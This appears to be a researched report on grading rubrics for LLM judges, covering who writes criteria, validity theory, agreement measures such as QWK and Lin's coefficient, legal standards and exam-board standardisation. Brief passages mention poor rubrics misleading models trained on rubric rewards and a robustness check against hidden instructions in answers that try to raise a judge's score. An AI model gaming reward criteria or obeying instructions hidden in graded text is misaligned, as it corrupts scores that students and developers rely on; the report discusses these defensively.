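# Expert-written and publicly sourced grading criteria for LLM judges

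## What is a rubric for an LLM judge, and who can write one?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores answers, or compares them with one another, usually against written criteria called a rubric. Rubrics come from education, where they list the qualities a marker should look for and how much each is worth. Exam boards write a type of rubric called a mark scheme for each question they set. An LLM judge can use a mark scheme, but it can just as easily use criteria written by a private tutor, a researcher or another language model, and it will return a score whoever wrote them.

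The choice of rubric matters because people now act on these scores. Automated engines (not necessarily language models) have scored most essays in Texas's state school tests since December 2023, according to The Austin Chronicle's *making the grade*. Human scoring would have cost up to $20 million more a year. England's exams regulator does not allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark (Ofqual, 2026). LLM judges also score benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, when the answers are too open for an answer key. Developers use rubric scores as rewards in training too, so a bad criterion can change how a model behaves as well as mismeasure it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, cites evidence that poor rubrics can mislead the models that supply those rewards.

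No published experiment seems to have compared a board specialist's rubric with one drawn from tutors' advice while keeping the judge, questions and answers the same. Most of the evidence comes from related comparisons, so it helps to state exactly what kind of rubric each study used and where it came from.

### What the judge receives and returns

The written phase of the Brazilian bar exam is a good example. Candidates write a legal document worth 5 points and answer four questions worth 1.25 each, and they need 6 points out of 10 to pass. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, mark such answers. For each one, the judge received the question, the maximum score, the candidate's answer, and the examining board's reference answer with commentary and table of points. The judge worked through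 the table and returned a score.

The points table is very precise. Part A of one criminal-law question is about what happens to a punishment when the convicted person dies. A candidate earns 0.20 for naming the principle that punishment does not pass to others, 0.35 for concluding that death ends liability to punishment, and 0.10 for citing a legal basis. The board accepts four names for the principle and any of three legal sources. The board also lists the totals a marker may award, which do not include 0.10, so a candidate who only cites an accepted legal source gets nothing.

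Other systems split the work up further. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric-based judging, send each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that a good impression on one does not leak into the next. For a yes/no criterion the judge replies "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a short reason. If *w* is a criterion's weight and *v* its verdict (1 for met, 0 for unmet), the final score is

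score = Σ(*w* × *v*) ÷ Σ(positive *w*), limited to the range 0 to 1.

An answer that meets the criteria weighted 3 and 1 but misses one weighted 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Negative weights work as penalties. Whoever writes the rubric therefore decides both what to credit and how much, and the weights can change a ranking even when everyone agrees on the criteria.

A judge may also receive exemplars, which are real answers with agreed marks. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on university chemistry answers that people had already graded against yes/no criteria. With five marked examples, the judge agreed with the human verdict on 80.7% of 819 decisions, compared with 78.0% without examples. Rao and Callison-Burch treat this small gain as descriptive because many of the decisions concern the same students' answers.

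Without a rubric, the judge still applies criteria, but they stay implicit in the model, where nobody can inspect them. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) links that opacity to inconsistent judgments. A written rubric can leave out something examiners reward, and applying it carefully won't correct the omission. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of rubrics for legal work, points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion its rubric lacks.

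### Holistic rubrics, analytic rubrics and checklists

With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall judgment, while with an analytic rubric the grader separately scores several dimensions, such as use of evidence and organisation. In a checklist, each criterion is a yes-or-no question (Chen and colleagues call these items "atomic"). In work on LLM judges, "rubric" can mean any of the three.

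The Brazilian table is close to a checklist with points attached, while essay marking at AQA, one of England's exam boards, relies more on overall judgement. AQA's *The anatomy of a mark scheme* (2019) describes a "level of response" scheme, in which each level has a band descriptor, a short account of the work typical of that level. The examiner starts at the lowest level and moves up until the descriptor matches the answer. If an answer mixes qualities from two levels, the examiner chooses the better fit overall and uses the mixture to set the mark within that level, so a mostly Level 3 answer with some Level 4 material gets a mark near the top of Level 3. The examiner makes one decision about all the qualities in a descriptor, even if it mentions four.

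There is some evidence that checklists of yes/no items suit LLM judges better than ordered scales, but it is not conclusive. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with labels for six criteria. On the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, the judge matched the label 87% of the time. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. However, a judge has fewer ways to be wrong on a yes/no question, and factual accuracy differs from criteria such as naturalness in more than its scale. Rao and Callison-Burch decline to rank the formats on this evidence. Breaking an essay criterion into yes/no items can also change what the criterion measures, as the invented example below shows.

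### Four sources of criteria

Board specialists write and revise mark schemes for an examining body. At AQA, a Lead Assessment Writer prepares the scheme, and a panel of subject teachers considers it alongside the questions. Examiners then read real scripts and meet for standardisation, which trains them to interpret the scheme in the same way. At that meeting they also discuss answers that nobody foresaw and decide how to mark them, and the final scheme includes the amendments.

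Much of the skill in writing a rubric is predicting how a rule will work before anyone uses it. In *What comes first*, Oates (2023), AQA's deputy head of assessment design, explains that the exam board trains its writers to draft the mark scheme before the question, because a scheme written afterwards tends to credit more than the question asked for. Oates also describes an eight-mark question on the colours of the rainbow, with one mark for each colour in the correct position and one for a completely correct list. The rule looks reasonable, but nobody can score seven, because a student with any error gets at most six and a student with none gets eight.

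Expertise in a subject is a different qualification from experience marking for an examination board. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. However, no examining body endorses these criteria, and there are no established official marks for a judge to match.

Published official material includes mark schemes, syllabuses, band descriptors and examiners' reports. Much of it is the work of board specialists, since a document backed by a board can also be open to the public. For example, AQA's *Mark scheme* (2020) for a GCSE History paper is on the board's website in its final version, which includes the standardisation amendments. The Brazilian answers and points tables are also official and public. A researcher with no contacts at a board may therefore still have the specialists' own words, but those words apply to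 only one paper. AQA warns readers against assuming that next year's scheme will follow this year's, since the details change with the questions.

Informal guidance is advice about what earns marks from people without an examining board's authority, such as tutors, preparation sites, bloggers and forum users, some of whom know a great deal. *EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns such advice into criteria. Given a writing task, a language model drafts search queries such as "how to write an engaging talk". The system scores the pages it finds for expertise and relevance, keeps the best five for each query, extracts their advice, merges the results and ranks them. The pages include university sites, academics' blogs and Reddit threads. The paper shows that a model can build a rubric from informal guidance, but it used general writing tasks with no examining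 board, so it did not test whether an examiner would agree with the rubric.

The Brazilian judge's instructions drew on informal guidance as well as the official documents. Pires and colleagues watched online videos by legal experts, preparation-course teachers and successful candidates to learn how marking works in practice. In one instruction, they suggest giving no credit when a candidate cites the right article but argues wrongly. This is consistent with the official table, which never awards the citation mark alone. Informal advice can therefore match official rules, at least where the rules are public and the tutors have read them. Pires and colleagues still list the reliance on videos as a limitation and recommend consulting specialists from the examining body, though they did not test how much difference that would make.

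Language models are the remaining source of rubrics. A developer can show a model the task and ask for criteria, which takes seconds. The model can also work from outside documents or from samples, such as by comparing good answers with bad ones. Developers often combine sources. In one arrangement that Chen and colleagues describe, a model drafts the rubric, experts revise it once, and LLM judges then apply it at scale.

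### Authorship, material and trial

Labels such as "expert" and "generated" conflate three questions: who wrote the criteria, what the writer drew on, and whether anyone tested the criteria on graded answers. Wadhwa and colleagues describe their source material as expert-authored guidance, but a language model wrote the criteria. The label "generated rubric" also covers criteria built from different kinds of material. *RubricHub* (2026), which presents a large collection of automatically built rubrics, groups automatic methods by whether they draw on the model's own knowledge, documents that people wrote, or records of which answers people preferred.

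Testing a rubric on marked work can matter as much as who wrote it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes an automatic method that learns criteria from experts' margin comments on a text, then revises the criteria where they fail to predict those comments. The experts never write a rubric, but the method uses their judgments to correct one. A specialist's first draft, written before anyone has read the work to be graded, has not been tested this way.

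| Rubric | Who wrote it | What it drew on | Trial on real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQA mark scheme | Lead Assessment Writer, with comments from teachers | Assessment objectives, expected answers, then students' scripts | Examiners read scripts and amend the scheme at standardisation |
| Pires and colleagues' judge instructions | Researchers, around the board's own answers and points tables | Official documents and online videos | Comparison with official marks on three exams, all of them passes |
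| Wadhwa and colleagues' criteria | A language model | Advice on the web | None on marked scripts; people rated the criteria themselves |
| *Feedback-to-Rubrics* | An automatic method | Experts' comments in the margin | Revision against those comments, which are not marks |

### One invented criterion in four wordings

Suppose a history exam asks: "Railways were the main reason that British towns grew in the nineteenth century. How far do you agree?" One criterion, worth six marks, is for the quality of the student's judgement. The question and all four wordings are invented for illustration.

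A board specialist, after reading some scripts, might write:

> An answer earns 5–6 marks if it weighs railways against at least one other cause and sustains a judgement throughout, with specific evidence. It earns 3–4 marks if it explains two or more causes but only asserts a judgement, often in the last sentence. It earns 1–2 marks if it describes causes without explaining their effect. An answer arguing that towns grew first and railways followed can earn full marks if the evidence supports it.

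A rubric taken from the board's published general descriptors might read:

An answer earns 5–6 marks for a complex explanation that leads to a sustained judgement, 3–4 marks for a developed explanation of more than one cause, and 1–2 marks for a simple explanation. Other valid points also earn credit.

A tutor's website might advise:

> For top marks, always give both sides, include at least three facts with dates, and finish with a conclusion that says which cause mattered most.

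And a model that has seen only the question might produce:

> Does the essay state a clear position? Does it discuss at least two causes besides railways? Does it use relevant historical evidence? Is the argument well organised?

Suppose a student argues throughout that the railways came too late to be the main cause. The student points to Manchester, which was growing fast before its first railway opened in 1830, weighs the railways against the cotton mills, and stops without a formal conclusion. The specialist's wording explicitly allows full marks for this essay. The published descriptors probably do too, but the judge has to decide without guidance that attacking the premise counts as a sustained judgement. The essay falls short of the tutor's advice on dates and on the conclusion, and it fails the item about two other causes on the model's checklist.

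A second student explains the railways and the mills in turn, includes three dates and names the railways as the main cause in the final line. This essay meets every requirement in the tutor's wording, but it gets only four marks under the specialist's because the student asserts the judgement without supporting it. Oates likewise argues that real mark schemes should reward the quality of a response over the use of key phrases that students have learned.

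The four wordings differ in how specific they are, where they draw the line between levels, and how they treat a good answer that nobody planned for. Their format matters less than it seems to, since a model can write levels if asked and the Brazilian board writes something close to a checklist. Official wording is also not always the most specific. In AQA's sample scheme for a Media Studies question, the top level requires "excellent, detailed and accurate" use of postmodern ideas, and the next one down requires "satisfactory, generally accurate" use. AQA's examiners learn the boundary between these levels from marked exemplars at standardisation, but a judge that has only the published grid must decide for itself where the boundary lies.

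## How can we tell whether one rubric gives more valid scores than another?

Whether the specialist's wording for the railways question is better than the tutor's depends on what the score is for. A student who wants to predict next summer's grade needs a rubric whose scores track those of the board's examiners, while a teacher who wants to know whether the student can reason about historical causes needs one that measures that skill. One rubric will often do both, but evidence that it does one isn't necessarily evidence that it does the other.

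### From an answer to a decision

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on scores, not a fixed property of the test and its mark scheme. AERA, APA and NCME, the American professional bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, take the same position in their *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). They also make anyone who uses scores in a new way responsible for justifying that use. If a company gives an exam board's published mark scheme to an LLM judge and sells the result as a predicted grade, it can't rely on the board's evidence of validity, because that evidence is about trained examiners.

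The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure, which is to write out the claims that lead from an answer to a decision and then test the doubtful ones. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who assess trainees in simulations, lists the kinds of evidence that suit each step. For the railways essay, the chain might be:

1. Scoring: the mark of 5 out of 6 reflects the quality of the judgement in this essay.
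2. Generalisation: the student would get a similar mark on another question of this kind, or from another marker.
3. Extrapolation: the student can weigh historical causes outside the exam.
4. Decision: the student should take the advanced history course.

A rubric affects the scoring step most directly, but the damage from a bad one can appear in later steps. If the tutor's rule about three dated facts became widely known, students would put dates in every essay. Their marks would stay consistent across questions and markers but become worse evidence of whether they could weigh causes.

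Kane's example was a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and it involved seven assumptions. Messick pointed out that none of them covered how the total score was calculated, and that a simple total lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. Any rubric with a weighted sum has the same property. For example, a student who gives no historical evidence can make up the lost marks through good organisation, unless the rubric's author has prevented it.

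### Omission and irrelevance

A rubric can misrepresent the construct, which is the knowledge or skill that an exam is meant to measure, by leaving part of it out. Psychometricians call this construct underrepresentation. A rubric can also let marks vary with something outside the construct, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. The model's checklist for the railways question has the first fault, because it omits whether the student weighs one cause against another. The tutor's advice has both faults, since it doesn't require support for the final judgement and it rewards dates for their own sake.

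Irrelevant features can raise or lower scores. Messick gives the example of a knowledge test that requires so much reading skill that poor readers get low scores whatever they know. Conversely, some students score too high on a reading test because they already know the passage. A rubric that requires a formal conclusion could do both, by helping a student who has memorised one and penalising a student who argued well without one.

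Before calling a feature irrelevant, though, evaluators have to define the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but that it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers set out to assess. Similarly, a formal conclusion might be irrelevant in a measure of historical reasoning but a fair requirement in a measure of essay writing. If two rubrics are meant to measure different things, even a large set of marked scripts can't show which one is right.

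Some of these checks don't require any student scripts. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) ask for a documented link between the rubric and the definition of the construct, and for experts to review the rubric for gaps and irrelevant criteria. A history teacher doing such a review could quickly spot the tutor's rule about dates. Reviewers will find it harder to predict where a judge will draw the line between two levels, or how often a criterion will distinguish between students. For example, if every student states a clear position, an item that rewards a clear position is relevant but raises every mark by the same amount.

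### Four measures of agreement

Most studies of LLM judges test a rubric by comparing the judge's marks with those of human examiners. For each of *n* scripts, let *x* be the examiner's mark and *y* the judge's mark. The marks have means x̄ and ȳ, standard deviations *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, and covariance *s*ₓᵧ, all calculated with *n* as the divisor.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of marks follow a rising straight line, whichever line that happens to be:

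*r* = *s*ₓᵧ ÷ (*s*ₓ × *s*ᵧ)

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap, in marks:

MAE = Σ|*y* − *x*| ÷ *n*

Lin's concordance coefficient (CCC) measures how closely the pairs follow the one line on which the judge's mark equals the examiner's. It falls when the judge is more generous or more severe overall, or spreads the marks differently:

CCC = 2*s*ₓᵧ ÷ (*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (ȳ − x̄)²)

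Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that would arise if someone shuffled the judge's marks at random among the scripts:

QWK = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of scripts that the examiner marks *i* and the judge marks *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected after shuffling. Because of the square, a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

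These measures can disagree about which rubric is better. Suppose the pass mark is 5 out of ten, and an examiner gives six scripts 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. With rubric A, the judge gives the same scripts 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With rubric B, it gives them 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and 6.

| Measure | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 2 marks | 1 mark |
| Lin's CCC | 0.59 | 0.83 |
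| QWK | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Exact matches | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Wrong passes | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong fails | 0 | 1 |

For QWK, rubric A misses by two marks on every script, so the average squared gap is 4. Pairing each of the examiner's six marks with each of the judge's six gives 36 combinations, with an average squared gap of 9.83, and 1 − 4/9.83 is 0.59. Rubric B has an average squared gap of 1, against 5.83 over all the pairings, which gives 0.83. Lin's coefficient comes out the same because, for whole-number marks and variances that divide by *n*, the two formulas are algebraically equal. (Software that divides by *n* − 1 would report a CCC of 0.64 for rubric A.)

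So correlation favours A and QWK favours B, but the higher QWK doesn't by itself make B the better rubric. A gives every script two marks too many, so anyone with a few examiner-marked scripts could spot the error and subtract two to get every mark right. Rescaling can't correct B's marks, because B puts scripts in the wrong order, including the two weakest. A is therefore better for ranking students or for someone who can first check the judge against examiners, while B is better for someone who has to use the raw marks.

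Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how to grade open-text legal answers, likewise notes that correlation can be perfect even when every grade is three points too high. This error doesn't affect a ranking, but it can turn a fail into a pass. Nagl also warns that adjusting the points-to-grades conversion to match human marks changes the standard, so the examiner should decide whether to do it. In the example, subtracting two marks is harmless if the aim is to predict the examiner's marks, but someone with the authority to set the standard has to approve it if the judge's marks will count.

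QWK also depends on how varied the scripts are, which can mislead anyone who compares studies. Suppose the examiner had given the six scripts 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the judge had been alternately one mark too high and one mark too low, as with rubric B. The MAE would still be 1, but the QWK would drop from 0.83 to 0.14 because there would be so little real difference between the scripts. A QWK of 0.7 from one exam and 0.6 from another therefore don't show which rubric is better, and both rubrics need to be tested on the same scripts.

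Human marks also contain errors, which limit how closely any rubric's scores can match them. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means no random error, the reliability of their average grades was 0.96, while that of one professor's grades was 0.58. If the errors are random, even a judge that perfectly tracked what the professors have in common would correlate at about 0.76 (the square root of 0.58) with any one of them. A much higher correlation with a single professor would suggest that the rubric had captured that professor's habits. The average mark from several independent markers is a much better target.

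### The circularity objection

A more basic problem is that testing rubrics against a board's marks gives an advantage to a rubric written by the board's own specialists. Those specialists wrote the mark scheme that the examiners trained on, so their rubric should predict the examiners' marks. Suppose the scheme rewarded stock conclusions. The examiners and a judge using the scheme would both reward them, and so would agree closely. A judge using a historian's rubric that ignored conclusions would agree less with the examiners, even if that rubric measured historical reasoning better.

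Matching the board is arguably the right target when someone wants to predict the board's grade. This view of validity dates back at least to the 1920s, when people described a test as valid for any criterion it estimated accurately, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, a history on the website of the examining body Cambridge Assessment. Messick wanted a broader concept but accepted this view for pure prediction. If the performance to be predicted needs reading skill as well as subject knowledge, the reading demands of a knowledge test are relevant. By the same logic, a student practising for an exam whose examiners reward stock conclusions is better off with a rubric that rewards them.

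The reply seems right, but it only supports claims about the grade. A school that used the same scores to decide who could reason about history would need other evidence. Agreement also isn't guaranteed, even for official criteria, because a judge with only the written scheme lacks the examiners' training and might match them poorly (a later section gives the actual results). Poor agreement would be evidence about what the written scheme leaves out, but good agreement would be weaker evidence that the construct is the right one.

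Two scoring systems can also agree about equally well with human markers while measuring different things. Casabianca and colleagues at the testing company ETS compared an early version of GPT-4 with e-rater, an older engine that scores essays from features such as grammar and organisation. On a small set of TOEFL essays, the two systems had similar QWKs with human ratings but gave the same score to only half of the essays. The researchers caution that even strong agreement with human ratings doesn't show that a system's reasons for its scores are appropriate, and recommend that experts annotate machine-scored answers at every score level.

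A more direct test is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes as it should. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, did this with essays by learners of English. They made eight kinds of edit, such as adding spelling errors, simplifying the language, or shuffling the sentences across the whole essay. For each kind, they averaged the change in score over all the essays. Older language models they had trained on human scores agreed better with the human raters than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did without such training, but struggled to detect damage to an essay's structure. The three newer models responded to errors, language complexity and organisation.

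Wang and colleagues took the features from existing rubrics for English tests, so their experiment checks whether a model follows a rubric's priorities, and a judge could pass even if the rubric is bad. To compare rubrics, researchers would have to base the edits on the definition of the construct instead. For the railways essay, deleting the passage that weighs the mills against the railways should lower the mark, and adding three pointless dates should not change it. With the tutor's rubric, the deletion might not lower the mark, and the dates might raise it.

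### What the law asks of a grade

In a review, Nagl notes that language technology researchers tend to treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade, whereas under examination law a grader should apply a stated standard and justify the result. The law also accepts that a good answer may differ from the reference answer. Nagl adopts the legal view, so agreement with human grades is not enough to show that scores are valid.

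German law, the review's main example, also allows for the official mark to be wrong. An examiner sets the standard for a task and must apply it equally to every script. However, the examiner may not mark a defensible conclusion wrong if the candidate reached it by consistent and weighty argument, and a court will check this in full. The examiner also may not penalise the same error twice, for example by deducting marks for an early wrong decision and again for every later step that follows logically from it. The examiner must personally read the script, give the essential reasons for the grade, though not for every point, and reconsider the mark if the candidate raises a substantiated objection.

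Under European Union law, candidates have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. Their exam scripts and the examiner's comments are personal data. The AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and from 2 December 2027 their providers and users will have to meet requirements such as accuracy, logging and competent human oversight.

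Nagl uses these rules and measurement theory to derive eight requirements for grading open-text answers. The checks in the table come mostly from the safeguards and open questions in the same review.

| Requirement | What it means | A check that goes beyond agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The score reflects legal skill, not length or style | Padding doesn't raise the score, and a faithful paraphrase doesn't change it |
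| Reliability | The score changes little with the grader, run or occasion | Repeat the scoring with several runs and two judges |
| Reasons | The candidate can understand and contest the grade | Software confirms that each quoted passage exists, and a person decides whether it earns the credit |
| Defensible alternatives | A sound answer that departs from the reference isn't wrong, and an error counts once | A version of the answer that takes another sound path keeps its credit |
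| Robustness | Tricks don't raise the score | Hidden instructions and invented legal authorities gain nothing |
| Cost and scale | Grading is fast enough for feedback and benchmarks | Measure the examiner's time as well as the model's |
| Formative value | The student learns what was missing and why | Test whether students improve after the feedback |
| Examiner control | The examiner sets the standard and makes the decision | Test whether examiners catch confident wrong proposals |

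The source of a rubric seems most likely to matter for the requirement about defensible alternatives. In Nagl's example, question A, worth four points, decides whether question B, worth six, arises. A candidate who soundly answers "no" to A never reaches B. Marking the answer out of ten would cap it at four, which penalizes a correct path, while marking it out of four would give full marks for much less work. The rubric needs a rule for comparing the two paths, and the reference answer doesn't contain one because it follows only one path. A model that drafts a rubric from the reference answer therefore has to guess the rule, as does a tutor unless the examiners have published theirs.

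Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on answers with alternative paths or follow-on errors. This gap is serious because such answers may be rare in an ordinary sample of scripts, so a rubric could mishandle all of them and still have a high QWK. The legal duties don't bind an English history board, but the gap matters there too, for example when the student attacks the premise of the railways question.

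### A fair test of source

A fair test would have the same judge score the same scripts using rubrics that have the same format and similar length, and differ only in where the criteria came from. One version could use ten unpublished exam questions with 100 scripts each. Six board specialists and six people working only from tutors' advice would each write a rubric for every question before seeing any answers. An editor who didn't know who had written each rubric would put them all into a common template without adding content, and the rubric writers would confirm that the meaning hadn't changed. The judge would then score every script three times under each of the 12 rubrics for its question, producing 36,000 scores. Several official examiners who had written none of the rubrics would mark the scripts independently, without seeing the judge's scores.

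Comparing sources of rubrics requires several authors from each source, because people with the same background write rubrics of very different quality. In an invented example, four specialists' rubrics have mean absolute errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.4 marks, and four tutors' rubrics have errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6. The specialists are better by 0.2 marks on average, but a study with one author from each group would put the tutor ahead in 4 of the 16 pairings. Adding thousands more scripts would only measure the gap between those two authors more precisely. The analysis has to treat authors and questions, as well as scripts, as samples from larger populations.

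Specificity is the hardest thing to hold constant. A board specialist's rubric may do better just because it names acceptable answers to this question, while the tutor's advice covers every essay of the type. If so, the benefit might come from writing criteria for the question, which a tutor or a model could also do. But knowing which answers to accept may be what the specialist contributes, and a study that made every rubric equally specific could remove the effect it was looking for. It would be best to compare rubrics as people normally write them, to see which source to choose in practice, and also to compare rubrics matched for specificity, to help explain why one source does better.

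Extra material causes a similar problem. If only the official rubric comes with a reference answer or exemplars, the study also tests their effect. Revision matters too, because a mark scheme that examiners have amended after reading scripts has an advantage over a first draft. Researchers could give every author the same practice scripts or give them to none, but if only the specialists had them, researchers can't attribute the result to expertise.

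The judge's training data is another confound. Exam boards publish their mark schemes, so a model may have been trained on the official scheme for a past paper. The tutor's rubric would then look better than it is, because the judge could fill the rubric's gaps with what it had memorized. The bias could also favour the official scheme, if its wording helped the judge to retrieve published answers and their marks. Casabianca and colleagues want test developers to report what data went into a model's pre-training, but developers of commercial models often don't disclose this in detail. Unpublished exam papers are safer to use. It also helps to score some scripts from old and new papers without a rubric. If the judge does much better on the old papers, it may have memorized them, though they may just be easier to mark.

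For studies of generated rubrics, Nagl recommends several baselines: an independent expert's rubric, the generated rubric before and after an expert revises it, and a judge with no rubric. If the claim is about new exams, any tuning should use different questions from the final test, not just different scripts. The results should include wrong passes and wrong fails alongside the correlation. It also makes sense to report agreement before and after correcting for overall severity, so that a rubric like A in the worked example doesn't rank below one like B because of an error that subtracting a constant would fix.

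Nagl also suggests separating the variation in scores that comes from runs, rubrics and judges from the real variation between scripts. Repeating the runs alone can be falsely reassuring, because a poor rubric can cause the same error every time. Using a second judge helps show whether a result depends on the model. If specialists' rubrics beat tutors' rubrics with one model and lose with another, the result reflects how those models interpret instructions and doesn't yet show which source is better.

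## What do official examiners know that public guidance leaves out?

Official examiners practise on marked scripts, get corrections from senior colleagues and ask for rulings on unusual answers. An LLM judge that has only the written mark scheme lacks this training. How much a better rubric could make up for it depends on how much of what examiners learn can be written down.

### From a draft question to a grade

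AQA starts developing its questions more than a year ahead and writes the mark schemes at the same time, according to AQA's *A whistle-stop guide to setting, marking and grading exams*. At this stage, the schemes are predictions of what students will write.

After the exam, senior examiners test that prediction on real scripts at a meeting that boards call pre-standardisation. Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014) describes these meetings, based on visits to and interviews with the seven boards that then offered these qualifications in England. The principal examiner, who sets the marking standard for the paper, meets the team leaders for a day, or for two or three days if examiners will mark on screen. They agree marks for scripts from across the ability range and amend the scheme where the answers reveal a gap. In the railways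 example, this is when they would add the sentence about towns that grew first.

The agreed scripts then become training material. At a face-to-face standardisation meeting, the principal examiner goes through exemplars, and small teams mark practice scripts one at a time, comparing marks after each. The team leader records everyone's marks, which should converge from script to script. Online, examiners mark the practice scripts alone and can then see the agreed mark, the reasons for it and notes on where the student earned each mark, as Ofqual's *Online standardisation* describes. Examiners usually have to mark another five to ten scripts to the required standard before they can continue. Cambridge International requires every examiner to pass such a test for every component in every exam series, according to its guide *Producing assessments*.

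Practice has varied, though. In 2013, the International Baccalaureate (IB) standardised only a third of its components online or by webinar. The rest used another method or none, in some cases because the principal examiner did all the marking. IB examiners who marked on paper took no qualifying test, and team leaders first checked their marking after they had completed 30 to 40 per cent of it.

Boards continue to check examiners during marking. In on-screen marking, they mix in "seeds", which are answers whose marks senior examiners have already agreed, and examiners can't tell them from other answers. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that an examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop and retrain, and that the board may correct that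 examiner's earlier marks. In 2013, many boards allowed a difference of up to 6% of the marks, or three marks on a 50-mark paper, because good examiners can reasonably disagree. In maths the allowance could be zero. AQA requires examiners to refer an unusual answer to the Lead Examiner if nobody raised it at standardisation. An LLM judge could also flag such an answer, but someone with authority would have to be available to rule on it.

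AQA sets grade boundaries only after examiners have marked the scripts, according to its *Grade boundaries* (2024). Boards also use statistical predictions about the whole group of students. For example, Ofqual's *Summer 2025 data exchange procedures in England* (2025) include a prediction based on how students' 2023 A-level maths results related to their 2021 GCSE results. The mark scheme contains none of this. Even an LLM judge that perfectly reproduced the examiners' marks on a new paper couldn't determine which mark would earn an A until the board had set the boundary.

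### What makes human marking more reliable?

The best evidence on training comes from experiments that gave some examiners more of it than others. In *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010) recruited 12 experienced examiners and 12 new ones to mark A-level psychology. All of them first marked 600 answers with only the questions and the mark scheme. They then marked practice answers, read a team leader's marks and written explanations, and discussed their marking in a phone call. Half also attended a meeting. After the training, everyone marked a matched set of answers, and the researchers compared the examiners' marks from before and after the training with the team leaders' marks.

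After training, examiners' marks were closer to the team leaders' on every type of question except a four-mark question, where they became less accurate and the new examiners who attended the meeting did especially badly. The meeting helped slightly on two-mark questions but gave no overall advantage on the 12-mark essays, where the new examiners trained remotely improved more than those who had met. Accuracy also improved on similar questions that the training hadn't covered. However, no group kept marking without training, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The essays were highly structured and factual, with a prescriptive mark scheme, so the result may not apply to essays that leave more room for judgement.

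Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004), in *What makes marking reliable?*, found less benefit. In one study, all the examiners had the mark scheme, and some also marked exemplar scripts and received feedback on their marking. In the other, all had the scheme and exemplars, but only some attended a meeting. Neither the exemplars nor the meetings improved reliability. According to Raikes and colleagues, the examiners in the study of meetings were experienced markers of GCSE History, and it made no difference whether they agreed on an interpretation together or the principal examiner tried to impose one.

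Experience may explain part of the difference between these results. Raikes and colleagues also describe a 2007 study that compared experienced examiners with maths and physics graduates who had never taught or examined. On questions that needed more complex marking, a standardisation meeting improved the graduates' accuracy much more than the experienced examiners'. Experienced examiners may already know most of what a new set of exemplars could teach them. An LLM judge might resemble either group, since it was trained on a great deal of text about exams but has never had a team leader correct its marks. The null result for experienced historians is therefore weak evidence against giving exemplars to a judge.

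Trained markers don't seem to need teaching experience for most questions. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) gave 57 graduates, trainee teachers, teachers and experienced markers the usual training and had them mark the same 98 students' work in English. Markers without teaching experience were slightly less reliable on the Shakespeare reading and writing tasks. All the markers were trained, so the study doesn't show how a graduate would mark with the scheme alone.

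The type of mark scheme is also closely related to reliability. *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features* (Child, Munro and Benton, 2015) distinguishes objective schemes, which list one- or two-word answers, from points-based schemes, which give a mark for each creditworthy idea, and levels-based schemes, like the one AQA uses for essays. It cites a study in which markers agreed most with objective schemes and least with levels-based ones. But boards use levels-based schemes for the questions that are hardest to mark, so the scheme may cause only part of the difference.

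The consistency of grading varies widely by subject. A 2018 Ofqual study compared students' grades with the "definitive" grade, which is based on senior examiners' marks. Students received the definitive grade about 96% of the time in maths but only about half the time in English language and literature, according to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*. Tes reported that students had a more than 95% chance of being within one grade of it in every qualification Ofqual examined. An LLM judge that matches one official examiner's English grade half the time might therefore be doing about as well as another examiner.

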